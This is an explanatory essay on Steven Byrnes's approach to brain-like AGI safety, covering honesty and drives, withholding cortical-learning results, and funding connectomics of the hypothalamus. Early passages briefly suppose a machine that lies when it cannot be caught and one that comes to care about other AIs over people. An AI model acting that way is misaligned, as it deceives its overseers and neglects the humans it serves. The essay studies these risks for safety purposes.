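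Human drives also evolved among people of roughly similar power. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers might mock, exile or even kill anyone who tried to dominate their group. Decent behaviour may depend partly on the risk of such punishment. Byrnes reminds Sutton that Europeans often killed or enslaved Native Americans when they could have traded with them. He uses this as a warning about machines that don't care about people, but the Europeans presumably had ordinary human social drives. On the other hand, he notes that people look after pets and frail parents who couldn't fight back.

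Byrnes was long undecided about whether a machine would be honest if nobody could catch it lying. When tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that such a machine would have no reason to be honest. But he also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and will happily annoy people if he is sure he's right. He concludes that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

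Byrnes thinks it is safer for this pride to grow out of something the machine already enjoys than out of a wish to please particular people. For example, a machine that hated being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing so itself. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that he may like it partly because it describes him.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that people should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. That standard is reasonable for a machine that others can restrain. But if 99.99 per cent of a machine's actions were acceptable, 100 in every million would still be unacceptable. If the machine were more powerful than everyone else, one of those might be impossible to undo.

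Programmers would also have to decide whom the machine should care about. People can sympathize with teddy bears, yet they sometimes feel no sympathy for other people. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and speech to direct the machine's sympathy towards humans, but he worries that it could come to care about other AIs and not about people. The right strength for each drive is also hard to work out in advance, and he expects finding it to take trial and error. Programmers could safely run those trials only on machines too weak to overpower them, and the results couldn't directly show how a stronger machine with the same drives would behave.

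## Withholding results on the cortical learning algorithm

Finding a safe set of drives could take many years, and scientists might gain some of that time by slowing research on how the cortex learns. Byrnes recommends that people who do this research keep their results private or work on something else. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he writes that he wishes everyone would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms, at least until safety research is much further along.

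Byrnes makes a broader request in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). He asks AI researchers to keep ideas that could lead to AGI off preprint servers, code-sharing sites and conference programmes, and asks their managers not to base hiring, pay or promotion on open publications. He notes that companies in almost every other industry publish far less than AI companies do, citing SpaceX as an example. He thinks a pause on training very large models could backfire if AGI depends on new algorithms, because it would push researchers towards finding them. He doubts that asking for secrecy will delay AGI by much, but says he has no better ideas. In June 2026 he added a note saying he basically stands by the post.

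### What Byrnes leaves out

Byrnes used to write more freely about the neocortex. A reader who admired those posts asked whether he should keep some of the research private. Byrnes replied that he already had ideas about the fine details. He said they might be wrong, but he hadn't seen them in the literature and didn't plan to post or pursue them. He had also shown one draft to a couple of people before posting it, and neither saw a problem.

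In his later work, he writes about the rewards and error signals that train the learning subsystem, but much less about how the cortex builds and updates its model of the world. He has said that the "gory details" of the neocortical algorithm are the last thing he hopes anyone will discover about the brain.

He also declines to discuss some questions with other safety researchers. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* includes a typical exchange, in which Byrnes says his opinions about some aspect of AGI are either wrong or "infohazards" (true information that could do harm if it spread). The other researcher objects that the answers would help with safety work. Byrnes thinks this person should work on something else until somebody publishes the answer, or plan for each possible answer.

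Byrnes explains most fully which results he would withhold in a forum reply to someone who had proposed strict conditions for calling an idea an infohazard. He disagreed with the condition that there be evidence the idea already worked in real AI systems at scale. He compared today's AI to aeroplanes and AGI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. Inventing rocket fuel would be progress towards the rocket, but it wouldn't make any aeroplane fly better. For the same reason, he thinks the most hazardous AI research is done by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models don't do anything impressive.

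Byrnes cares more about who is speaking and who will listen. Somebody has probably already proposed the missing idea without being noticed, so an unknown person who repeats it does little harm. A prominent researcher who explains it in a keynote, or anyone who releases working code, could do much more harm. If other people are likely to publish the idea before AGI arrives, Byrnes would rather keep quiet and use it once it is public. He decides case by case, which he finds stressful, and says he will never know whether he is making the right decisions.

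### How much time silence could buy

Byrnes thinks that knowing the details of how the cortex learns helps a lot in making AI powerful and very little in making it safe, though some of his readers disagree. If he is right, each early insight into cortical learning brings AGI closer and leaves safety researchers less time. He argues that they couldn't make up for the lost time by hiring more people at the end, because new ideas about what goals a machine should have may take years to develop, however many people work on them. Persuading everyone else could take even longer, as it did with plate tectonics.

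Other safety researchers have argued that delay could make the final stage more dangerous. If someone finds the algorithm later, the world will have more computer chips to run it on, so AI might improve more suddenly. Byrnes replies that the world already has enough chips for a sudden jump, so waiting wouldn't make this much worse.

How much delay a group can cause depends on whether it has already found the algorithm. Suppose ten groups are searching, each equally likely to succeed at any moment, and each would take 20 years on average working alone. The first success would come after two years on average. If one group gave up, the other nine would need about 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months. But if one group had already found the algorithm and kept it secret, the delay would be the full 2.2 years that the others would need to find it.

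Most researchers are in the first position, or have only a small piece of the answer. Even 2.2 years might not be enough. In the earlier example, where neuroscientists explained compassion six years too late, they would still be almost four years late.

### Whether others would find it anyway

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus. Their list can't show how common this is, because they didn't count the discoveries that only one person made. The time between independent discoveries of the same thing also matters, since a gap of several years could be enough to help safety researchers.

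The closest example in AI is backpropagation, the method used to calculate how to adjust the connections in most neural networks. Paul Werbos described it in his doctoral thesis in 1974, but few people noticed. In the mid-1980s David Parker, Yann LeCun, and a group that included David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton each developed it independently. If the cortical algorithm has a similar history, one researcher's silence might delay its discovery by others by a decade at an early stage, but only by months once the field is ready for the idea.

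Cryptography provides a rare case in which the first discoverers kept quiet. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ did not tell the public until 1997, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented essentially the same method in 1977, so GCHQ's silence delayed public knowledge of it by about four years.

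Byrnes treats the expectation that someone else will publish anyway as a reason to wait, though people usually cite it as a reason to publish. He argues that safety researchers will get the information eventually even if he says nothing. He is right that this reduces the harm of staying silent, but it also reduces the benefit. If AI systems start testing thousands of possible learning algorithms, other people may find the right one so quickly that keeping it secret would achieve very little.

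### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Byrnes says that if his private ideas are wrong, nobody loses anything by not hearing them. But some of his public forecasts depend on them. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he doesn't defend his view that language models will fall short of transforming the world, partly because he considers his reasons hazardous. In his 2026 note, he withdraws the word "plateau" and says language models may keep improving at some things but always be bad at other, very important ones. Readers can't tell whether his unpublished reasons predicted the progress language models have made since 2023, or whether that progress should have changed his mind.

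Withholding results can also keep useful information from safety researchers. A commenter on *"Endgame safety" for AGI* said that some researchers think nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical "Secret Knowledge X" that would help with both safety and building AGI. If someone publishes it later, safety researchers can use it then. If Google DeepMind discovers it and keeps it secret, its own safety team can use it, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors don't have it.

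The DeepMind example assumes that the company would use its lead for safety and that its employees could solve the problem without outside help. Another commenter, who mostly agreed with Byrnes, pointed out that safety researchers need some progress in AI to have systems to test their ideas on, but thought the field was very far from running out of such systems.

Withholding results also hurts a scientist's career. Publications lead to jobs, students and grants, so if only cautious researchers stop publishing, less cautious ones will gain more influence over the field. Byrnes's proposal that managers should stop rewarding open publication would reduce this problem within companies, but it wouldn't help a young neuroscientist who needs a university job.

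### Astera's plans to publish

One person's decision to withhold results matters less if a well-funded group intends to publish. According to the Forbes article reposted by QOSHE, Astera plans to publish its research openly, as OpenAI did in its early years. George hoped to expand his laboratory to 30 researchers in 2026, and the article suggests that openness may help Astera recruit people even though it can't match the pay at big technology companies.

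Astera says teams in its Neuro-AI programme can work on hard problems "unconstrained by the need to secure funding, garner profit, or publish results". Astera does not promise to publish in its description of the programme. This is compatible with what Forbes reported, since a laboratory can choose to publish without requiring its teams to.

Astera generally favours openness. When it launched a competition for unpublished work by graduate students in the life sciences, it stressed that publishing all scientific information in a usable form is important, though the competition had nothing to do with AGI. Astera could become more secretive, as OpenAI did when it needed more money and faced more competition. If Astera does publish how the cortex learns, Byrnes's silence will have delayed disclosure only until then, at most.

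### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action alone, whoever is most optimistic about the action tends to decide whether it happens. Someone may therefore take a harmful action even if everyone in the group means well and most of them correctly judge it to be harmful.

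Suppose ten laboratories find the cortical learning algorithm, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the algorithm has about a 65 per cent chance of becoming public. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to about 88 per cent.

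Wrongly withholding the result is much less likely to matter than wrongly publishing it. If publication would do more good than harm, and each of ten laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly staying silent, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. Publication also can't be undone, while a laboratory that withholds the result can still publish it later. A researcher who wants to publish therefore has reason to ask why others with the same result haven't.

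But by the same calculation, if one of the ten laboratories promises never to publish, the chance of release falls only from 65 to 61 per cent. If another laboratory has already decided to publish, the promise won't prevent the release.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should compare their reasons and sometimes defer to the group's judgement. That advice doesn't clearly favour Byrnes, because most neuroscientists and AI researchers don't share his view of the danger and would probably vote to publish a theory of the cortex. The curse supports his case only among people who already agree that publication could be harmful. The argument also assumes that the laboratories make independent mistakes. If they all underestimate the danger for the same reason, asking each other won't help.

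### Bird flu and nuclear fission

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. It wanted those details shared only with scientists and health officials who needed them.

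Nobody managed to set up a workable system for sharing the details with a selected group. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's request had delayed the details by about five or six months, and the journals left out nothing essential.

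The dispute had a larger effect on the research itself. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The US government introduced new rules for reviewing hazardous research. So even a failed attempt at secrecy gave governments time to act. But flu research was a small field with a recognised danger, and an official board could ask researchers to wait. Researchers who study cortical learning have no such board, and few of them think their work is dangerous.

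Physicists tried something similar in 1939. Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues to keep their measurements secret. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The next year, after the war had begun, American physicists withheld results, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that probably contained impurities and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable. Historians disagree about how much this held back the German project, but having a common enemy probably made it easier for the physicists to keep results secret.

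### Delay, small circles and publishing only on drives

A researcher who finds part of the cortical algorithm could delay publication, rather than publish at once or never, for a set period or until a specific event, such as the development of a reliable test of whether a machine cares about people. A fixed delay is easier to promise, but it may end before safety researchers are ready. Waiting for a safety result addresses that problem, but the researcher may wait indefinitely while another group takes the credit.

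Sharing results with a few trusted people would allow some criticism and give safety researchers access. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* discusses this approach for research on the inner workings of AI models. Byrnes accepts that he could share his ideas in secret, but says he may not know the other person well, that they may want to publish their own work, and that secrets can cause a lot of trouble.

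A small circle could also help people decide what to release. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* warns that one careful person's judgement isn't evidence that an idea is safe to publish. It recommends something like the policy of the AI company Conjecture, which sorted its projects by whether it would share them with named individuals, particular groups, or everyone. Byrnes once said he would welcome a board that gave a second opinion on his posts. Such a board would be easy to set up, and it would reduce the risk that the most optimistic person decides what gets published.

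Byrnes mostly follows the third option, publishing on drives and keeping quiet about learning. The two topics are hard to separate completely. An account of curiosity, which is a drive, could help someone build a capable machine. His proposal that the brain pauses some learning to keep empathy from fading is about a learning rule, but it would be more useful for building compassion than intelligence.

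*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* suggests a better way to choose. It compares research to a game in which each technology unlocks others, and the players must reach safe superintelligent AI before a dangerous kind. Whether a result does harm depends on what it unlocks and what people have already discovered. By that test, Byrnes has good reason to publish his ideas about empathy and to withhold a working rule for how the cortex updates its model of the world. A rough theory of curiosity is probably safe to publish too, since programmers already know several ways to reward novelty.

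## Funding research on drive circuits first

Withholding findings about the cortex can at best slow the reverse-engineering of cortical learning. A funder could also speed up understanding of the brain's innate drives by paying for research on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes especially favors connectomics, the mapping of every neuron in a brain and the connections between them.

### Differential technological development

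Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He thought governments probably couldn't stop people from developing a technology that could make a lot of money, but might influence which technologies arrived first. For example, he wanted defences against tiny self-replicating machines to be ready before many countries could build the machines.

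Michael Nielsen, who works at Astera, finds differential technological development hard to apply. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points out that a shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make the United States more willing to strike first. A vaccine protects people, but it could also let an army spread a disease without harming its own soldiers. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects few people would now call this protective.

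Byrnes warns that funders, who already rely on judgements of this kind, could create more problems than they solve. He wants independent people to keep re-evaluating each line of work. He hopes only to do better than chance at such forecasts.

Research on drives could go wrong in the same way as the missile shield. A company with a partial account of how the brain produces compassion might feel safe enough to go ahead with a machine it would otherwise have postponed.

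### Why a wiring map might help one side more

Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics would help researchers understand drives much more than cortical learning, because a wiring map shows mostly learned content in the cortex but innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He had probably read hundreds of papers that traced connections between brain regions by older, slower methods, and said he would happily trade 20 brain-scan papers for one such tracing paper.

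A map can change the order only if it saves much more time on drives than on the cortex. In the earlier example, capable machines arrived in 2039 and neuroscientists explained compassion in 2045. The table shows how a map might change those dates.

| Years saved on drives | Years saved on the cortex | Compassion explained | Capable machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2045 | 2039 | 6 years late |
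| 7 | 0 | 2038 | 2039 | 1 year early |
| 7 | 2 | 2038 | 2037 | 1 year late |
| 4 | 4 | 2041 | 2035 | 6 years late |

Given these dates, the map has to shorten research on drives by at least six years more than it shortens research on the cortex. If it shortens both by four years, the gap stays the same and AGI arrives four years sooner, which leaves less time for other safety research.

### A $150 million proposal

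In August 2025, Marblestone and Andrew Payne proposed a budget for the idea in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which sets up non-profit research start-ups, each with a single goal and a limited lifetime. Payne leads one of them, E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping brains. They point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and that the best existing maps cover only small pieces of cortex.

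They asked Congress to give the US National Science Foundation (NSF) $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million would pay for staff, supplies and computing. A new start-up modelled on E11 would map five brains and publish the results for anyone to use.

Marblestone and Payne chose animals with contrasting social instincts: a male and a female mouse, a pair-bonding prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Tree shrews are territorial and more closely related to primates than mice are, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Wiring shared by all five brains may be basic to mammals, and any differences may help explain the animals' different social behavior.

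| Year | Promised result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, labelled with cell types and the main chemical messengers |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers search for drive circuits |
| 5 | Final data, access for outside users, and a workshop with government agencies |

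The schedule gives no date for the female mouse. A bigger weakness is that, with only one brain of each kind, researchers can't tell whether a difference belongs to the species or just to that animal. Prairie voles should also be compared with a closer relative than mice, such as meadow voles, which mostly don't form pairs.

### Whether a mouse brain could cost $30 million

Marblestone and Payne say that a mouse connectome once expected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost closer to $30 million. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) gives a much higher starting figure, adapted from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Imaging with electron microscopes would cost $300 million, and aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer would cost $800 million. Correcting the computer's mistakes by hand would bring the total to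 between $7 billion and $21 billion.

Payne expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging to a tenth, and better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. The first two steps would then cost between $38 million and $110 million, excluding proofreading, so a first brain for $30 million would require larger savings. Later brains should be cheaper because the laboratory would already own the equipment, and Payne mentions $10 million as a possible long-term price.

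Marblestone compares this with the Human Genome Project. He told Patel that the first genome cost about $3 billion and that the price then fell roughly a millionfold in ten years because companies competed to develop new methods. This is a good reason to pay for better tools before many maps, but brain mapping may not get cheaper as quickly.

There is no sign that anyone has funded the proposal. In August 2026, IFP, the US think tank that published it, was still asking for people to build the projects in its collection. The amount isn't the main obstacle, since $30 million is 7 per cent of the $429 million Congress gave the government's BRAIN Initiative for the 2026 budget year (SfN, 2026).

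Marblestone had hoped that a new NSF programme, now called X-Labs, might pay for a map of the mouse brain. The programme funds independent teams to develop technology, and NSF has said it intends to give first-stage awards to seven teams working on sensing and imaging instruments. Better microscopes would help, but mapping the brains would still need funding.

### Where the mapping stands in late 2026

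Nobody appears to have published a map of every connection in the mouse hypothalamus. In 2023 a team traced the nerve fibres of 7,180 hypothalamic neurons through the mouse brain. The tracings show which regions each neuron reaches, but not which cells it connects to there. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, has a government grant for a three-dimensional atlas of hypothalamic cell types and connections, according to FindATrial's *Mapping the connections and structures of the mouse hypothalamus*.

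The largest connectome projects have mostly studied parts of the brain other than the drive circuits. In April 2025, scientists published a map of half a billion connections in a mouse's visual cortex, and Princeton University (2025) reported that people were still proofreading it. A Harvard centre received $3.3 million in 2024 from a grant that runs until August 2028, according to AI Analytics' *BRAIN CONNECTS*. The centre is studying the hippocampus and nearby areas, and will estimate the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. These regions all belong to the learning subsystem, so the projects do little for the research on drive circuits that Byrnes wants to speed up.

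E11's work so far has also been in the hippocampus. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make neurons easier to tell apart. The team injected a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the instructions for one of 18 proteins. Several viruses infected each neuron at random, so one cell might make proteins 2, 7 and 15 while its neighbour made 4 and 11. The 262,143 possible combinations work as barcodes, which a computer can use to follow one neuron through a tangle of others or to find it again on the far side of a damaged patch.

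Barcodes let the computer trace labelled neurons eight times as far before making a mistake, but the team estimated that it had produced only about 100,000 different barcodes. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so about 700 would share each barcode. Many of these would be too far apart to confuse, but a whole-brain map would still need more barcodes.

The pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times as large. In December 2024, Payne planned to increase the volume tenfold every year and finish a mouse brain within five years. On that schedule, E11 Bio should reach about one cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. As of May 2026, its blog had not announced a volume larger than the pilot's.

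In September 2026, the NSF gave $19 million for a national brain-mapping observatory led by Davi Bock at the University of Vermont. About $16 million will go to Bock and $3 million to partners in San Diego (Flavin, 2026, *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*). Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain.

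The observatory's first subjects include mouse brains, shark eyes and a parasite that gets into the brain, so it isn't a smaller version of the Marblestone and Payne plan. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock wants to help other researchers with smaller, comparative projects instead of mapping another huge connectome. Someone could ask the observatory to compare the hypothalamus of two kinds of vole, but its announced plans don't give drive circuits priority.

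### What the worm's wiring diagram left out

Even a perfect wiring diagram might not explain a drive. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete one for the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*. Forty years later, nobody can predict all of the worm's behavior from it.

One reason is that neurons also communicate outside the connections on the map, by releasing neuropeptides that can drift to cells some distance away. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring diagram, partly because some signals travelled outside it.

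A researcher interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* concludes that wiring alone isn't enough to simulate a brain. He also wants to know the chemistry of each connection and to record activity across the whole animal as it behaves. Byrnes accepts that a connectome leaves out several things, including neuropeptides and their receptors.

But explaining one drive doesn't require predicting everything an animal does, and the fruit fly is a more hopeful example. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly's wiring diagram and each neuron's probable chemical messenger. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, it predicted which other cells would help the fly extend its mouthparts and feed, and experiments mostly confirmed the predictions.

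Feeding in response to sugar is a fast, innate reaction, the kind a wiring map should explain best. Loneliness builds up over days and may depend more on neuropeptides. A map of the mouse hypothalamus would therefore probably help sooner with reflexes than with the social drives that matter most to Byrnes.

E11's method could reduce this problem by labelling molecules as well as tracing cells. Its pilot identified some proteins at synapses. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) describes another method that uses light microscopes to map individual connections and can also show specific molecules. Neither method has yet produced a complete map of a mammal's brain that includes neuropeptides and their receptors.

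### The same tools can map the cortex

Marblestone and Payne want to map whole brains, which in mammals consist mostly of the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks the cortical part of the map would help AI developers only slightly, but Marblestone expects more from it. He told Patel that a connectome would provide "a huge number of additional constraints" on theories of how the brain learns. For example, it would show whether the cortex connects planning areas to hearing the same way it connects them to sight. It might also help show whether the brain uses something like backpropagation.

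Payne promotes this use too. His 2024 roadmap says a mouse connectome could provide blueprints for AI that keeps learning and uses little energy, and invites partners who want to build more human-like AI. A neuroscientist at the start-up Flourish has said the company wants brain data at several scales to help find the brain's "core algorithm". These are the people who would use the data, though they may be wrong about how useful it will be.

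Commercial interest could make the problem worse. Marblestone said he had asked AI laboratories for money seven or eight years earlier and found little interest, though he thought that might have changed. A company that paid for a connectome to improve its AI would have good reason to start with the cortex.

A funder who shares Byrnes's worry could publish maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first, or pay for only those maps, which would cost less than mapping a whole brain. But a partial map would cut off the fibres that link these regions to the amygdala and cortex, where Byrnes expects to find the thought assessors. It would be more useful for finding innate detectors than for explaining how they come to respond to learned concepts.

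### The case against whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means building a computer program that thinks and behaves as a particular person would. Byrnes counts progress towards it as another benefit of connectomics, because people would understand the goals of a copied human better than the goals of a new kind of machine. But he doesn't expect emulation to arrive before brain-like AGI, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to copy a person can probably build that kind of AGI sooner.

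One critic argues that emulation research does more harm than good. Researchers would have to emulate parts of the brain before a whole one. AI developers could use those parts to make their systems more capable, while the parts that make a person decent might still be missing. The critic says that solving almost every problem in emulation would be very good, but that most projects would solve between 5 and 95 per cent of them, which would be quite bad.

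Filling the gaps with machine learning wouldn't solve this. A program might imitate a person well for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, because it would learn from its experiences in an inhuman way. Secrecy might contain the danger, but the critic doubts that such a large project could avoid leaks for so many years.

The critic mainly objects to research that reveals how the brain produces intelligence, and connectomics may be an exception if it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the learning algorithm. The critic cites Byrnes's argument here but believes it only "a little bit". An emulation project may also be an exception if Flourish or another group has already found the dangerous algorithms but hasn't yet built a dangerous machine, because the project would then have little left to reveal.

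This argument doesn't rule out mapping the hypothalamus, but it is a stronger objection to projects like E11's, because E11 presents brain simulation and human-like AI as reasons to map whole brains. A method that makes mapping cheap will be available to everyone, whatever its first funder intended.

### Whether the results would come in time

If Congress funded the proposal in 2027, the male mouse map would be ready in about 2029 and the maps of the other brains by about 2032. Scientists would then have to interpret the maps. The work could help if AGI arrives in the middle of Byrnes's range of 2031 to 2051, but probably not if it arrives at the beginning.

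Marblestone largely accepts this. He told Patel that a connectome wouldn't matter much if AI transformed the world within a few years. He thinks a timeline of about ten years is more likely. Having the maps by then, he thinks, would require "a really big push" costing hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars.

The mapping could also take longer. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it wasn't crazy to hope for complete primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that even a mouse connectome might take roughly a decade, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic. Byrnes answered that he had meant a possibility, not a forecast, and that barcoding might remove some of the obstacles. Three years later, E11's published results are encouraging but still closer to the engineer's timetable than to Byrnes's hope.

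### Other ways to spend the money

Maps of neuropeptides and their receptors would be a useful start. If one group of cells releases a neuropeptide and another has the receptor for it, the first may influence the second even without a direct connection. These maps can also lead quickly to experiments. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) mapped gene activity in one small part of the mouse hypothalamus and found markers for cells that send signals to particular places. They then silenced one group of these cells, and the mice gained weight. But such work usually starts with a behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, such as eating.

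Targeted circuit studies, such as the experiments that found the cells for loneliness in mice, are the only option here that directly tests what a cell does. A typical laboratory grant is roughly $600,000 a year, so $30 million a year would pay for about 50 such grants. These studies give AI developers almost no help with reverse-engineering the cortex, so they suit a funder worried about providing such help better than any general-purpose tool. Their weakness is that each laboratory tends to study one circuit at a time.

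Human tissue matters most if human social drives differ from those of rodents. Marblestone hopes to map the whole human steering subsystem. The human hypothalamus alone is about four cubic centimetres, eight times the size of a mouse brain, so mapping it would cost about $240 million at $30 million per mouse brain. E11's current barcodes wouldn't work on donated brains, because neurons have to be alive to make the barcode proteins. Comparing cell atlases of human and chimpanzee tissue is more practical for now.

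*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Payne, proposes a wider range of research. One proposal is to work out the brain's loss functions, the signals it learns from, which include rewards. This is close to what Byrnes wants. Other proposals include building detailed models of sensory systems, designing better artificial minds, and training AI on recordings of brain activity.

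Marblestone explained the last idea to Patel. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs could also learn to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same pictures. It might then represent animals more the way people do and be harder to fool. That could make AI more reliable, but it wouldn't make a program care about anyone. A funder who supported the whole roadmap might speed up research on cortical learning as much as research on drives.

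Funding should therefore probably go first to targeted studies of social drives and to molecular maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem in a few well-chosen species. A wiring map of the same regions should come next if the price falls. Marblestone and Payne's plan would produce more data, but it would also spend a lot of money on studying the cortex.

### What a funder should watch

The cost per cubic millimetre, including proofreading, is the easiest thing to check. If mapping a whole mouse brain cost $30 million, that would be about $60,000 per cubic millimetre. If E11 or anyone else can trace one cubic millimetre of hypothalamus for that price, a map of the whole region is affordable. A low price for hippocampus or cortex would be weaker evidence, since many hypothalamic fibres are thin and hard to trace.

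A better test is whether maps speed up discoveries about drives. One team could use a partial map to predict which cells carry touch signals to the mouse's isolation cells, then silence those cells and see whether the mouse still seeks company. Another team could look for the same cells without the map. If both teams take three years, the map has saved no time on that drive.

The funder also has to watch whether the data is helping researchers reverse-engineer cortical learning. One warning sign would be AI companies hiring the project's staff or paying it to map cortex first. A clearer sign would be a new learning algorithm, derived from the map, that worked better than existing ones.

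Finally, a funder could ask independent forecasters every year when they expect researchers to understand cortical learning, and when they expect an account of compassion good enough to program. Nielsen suggests that prediction markets might help with judgements like this. If the two dates don't move closer together after several years, the funding isn't changing which comes first. If both dates move earlier by the same amount, the funder should stop paying for the maps, because they are bringing AGI closer without making it safer.
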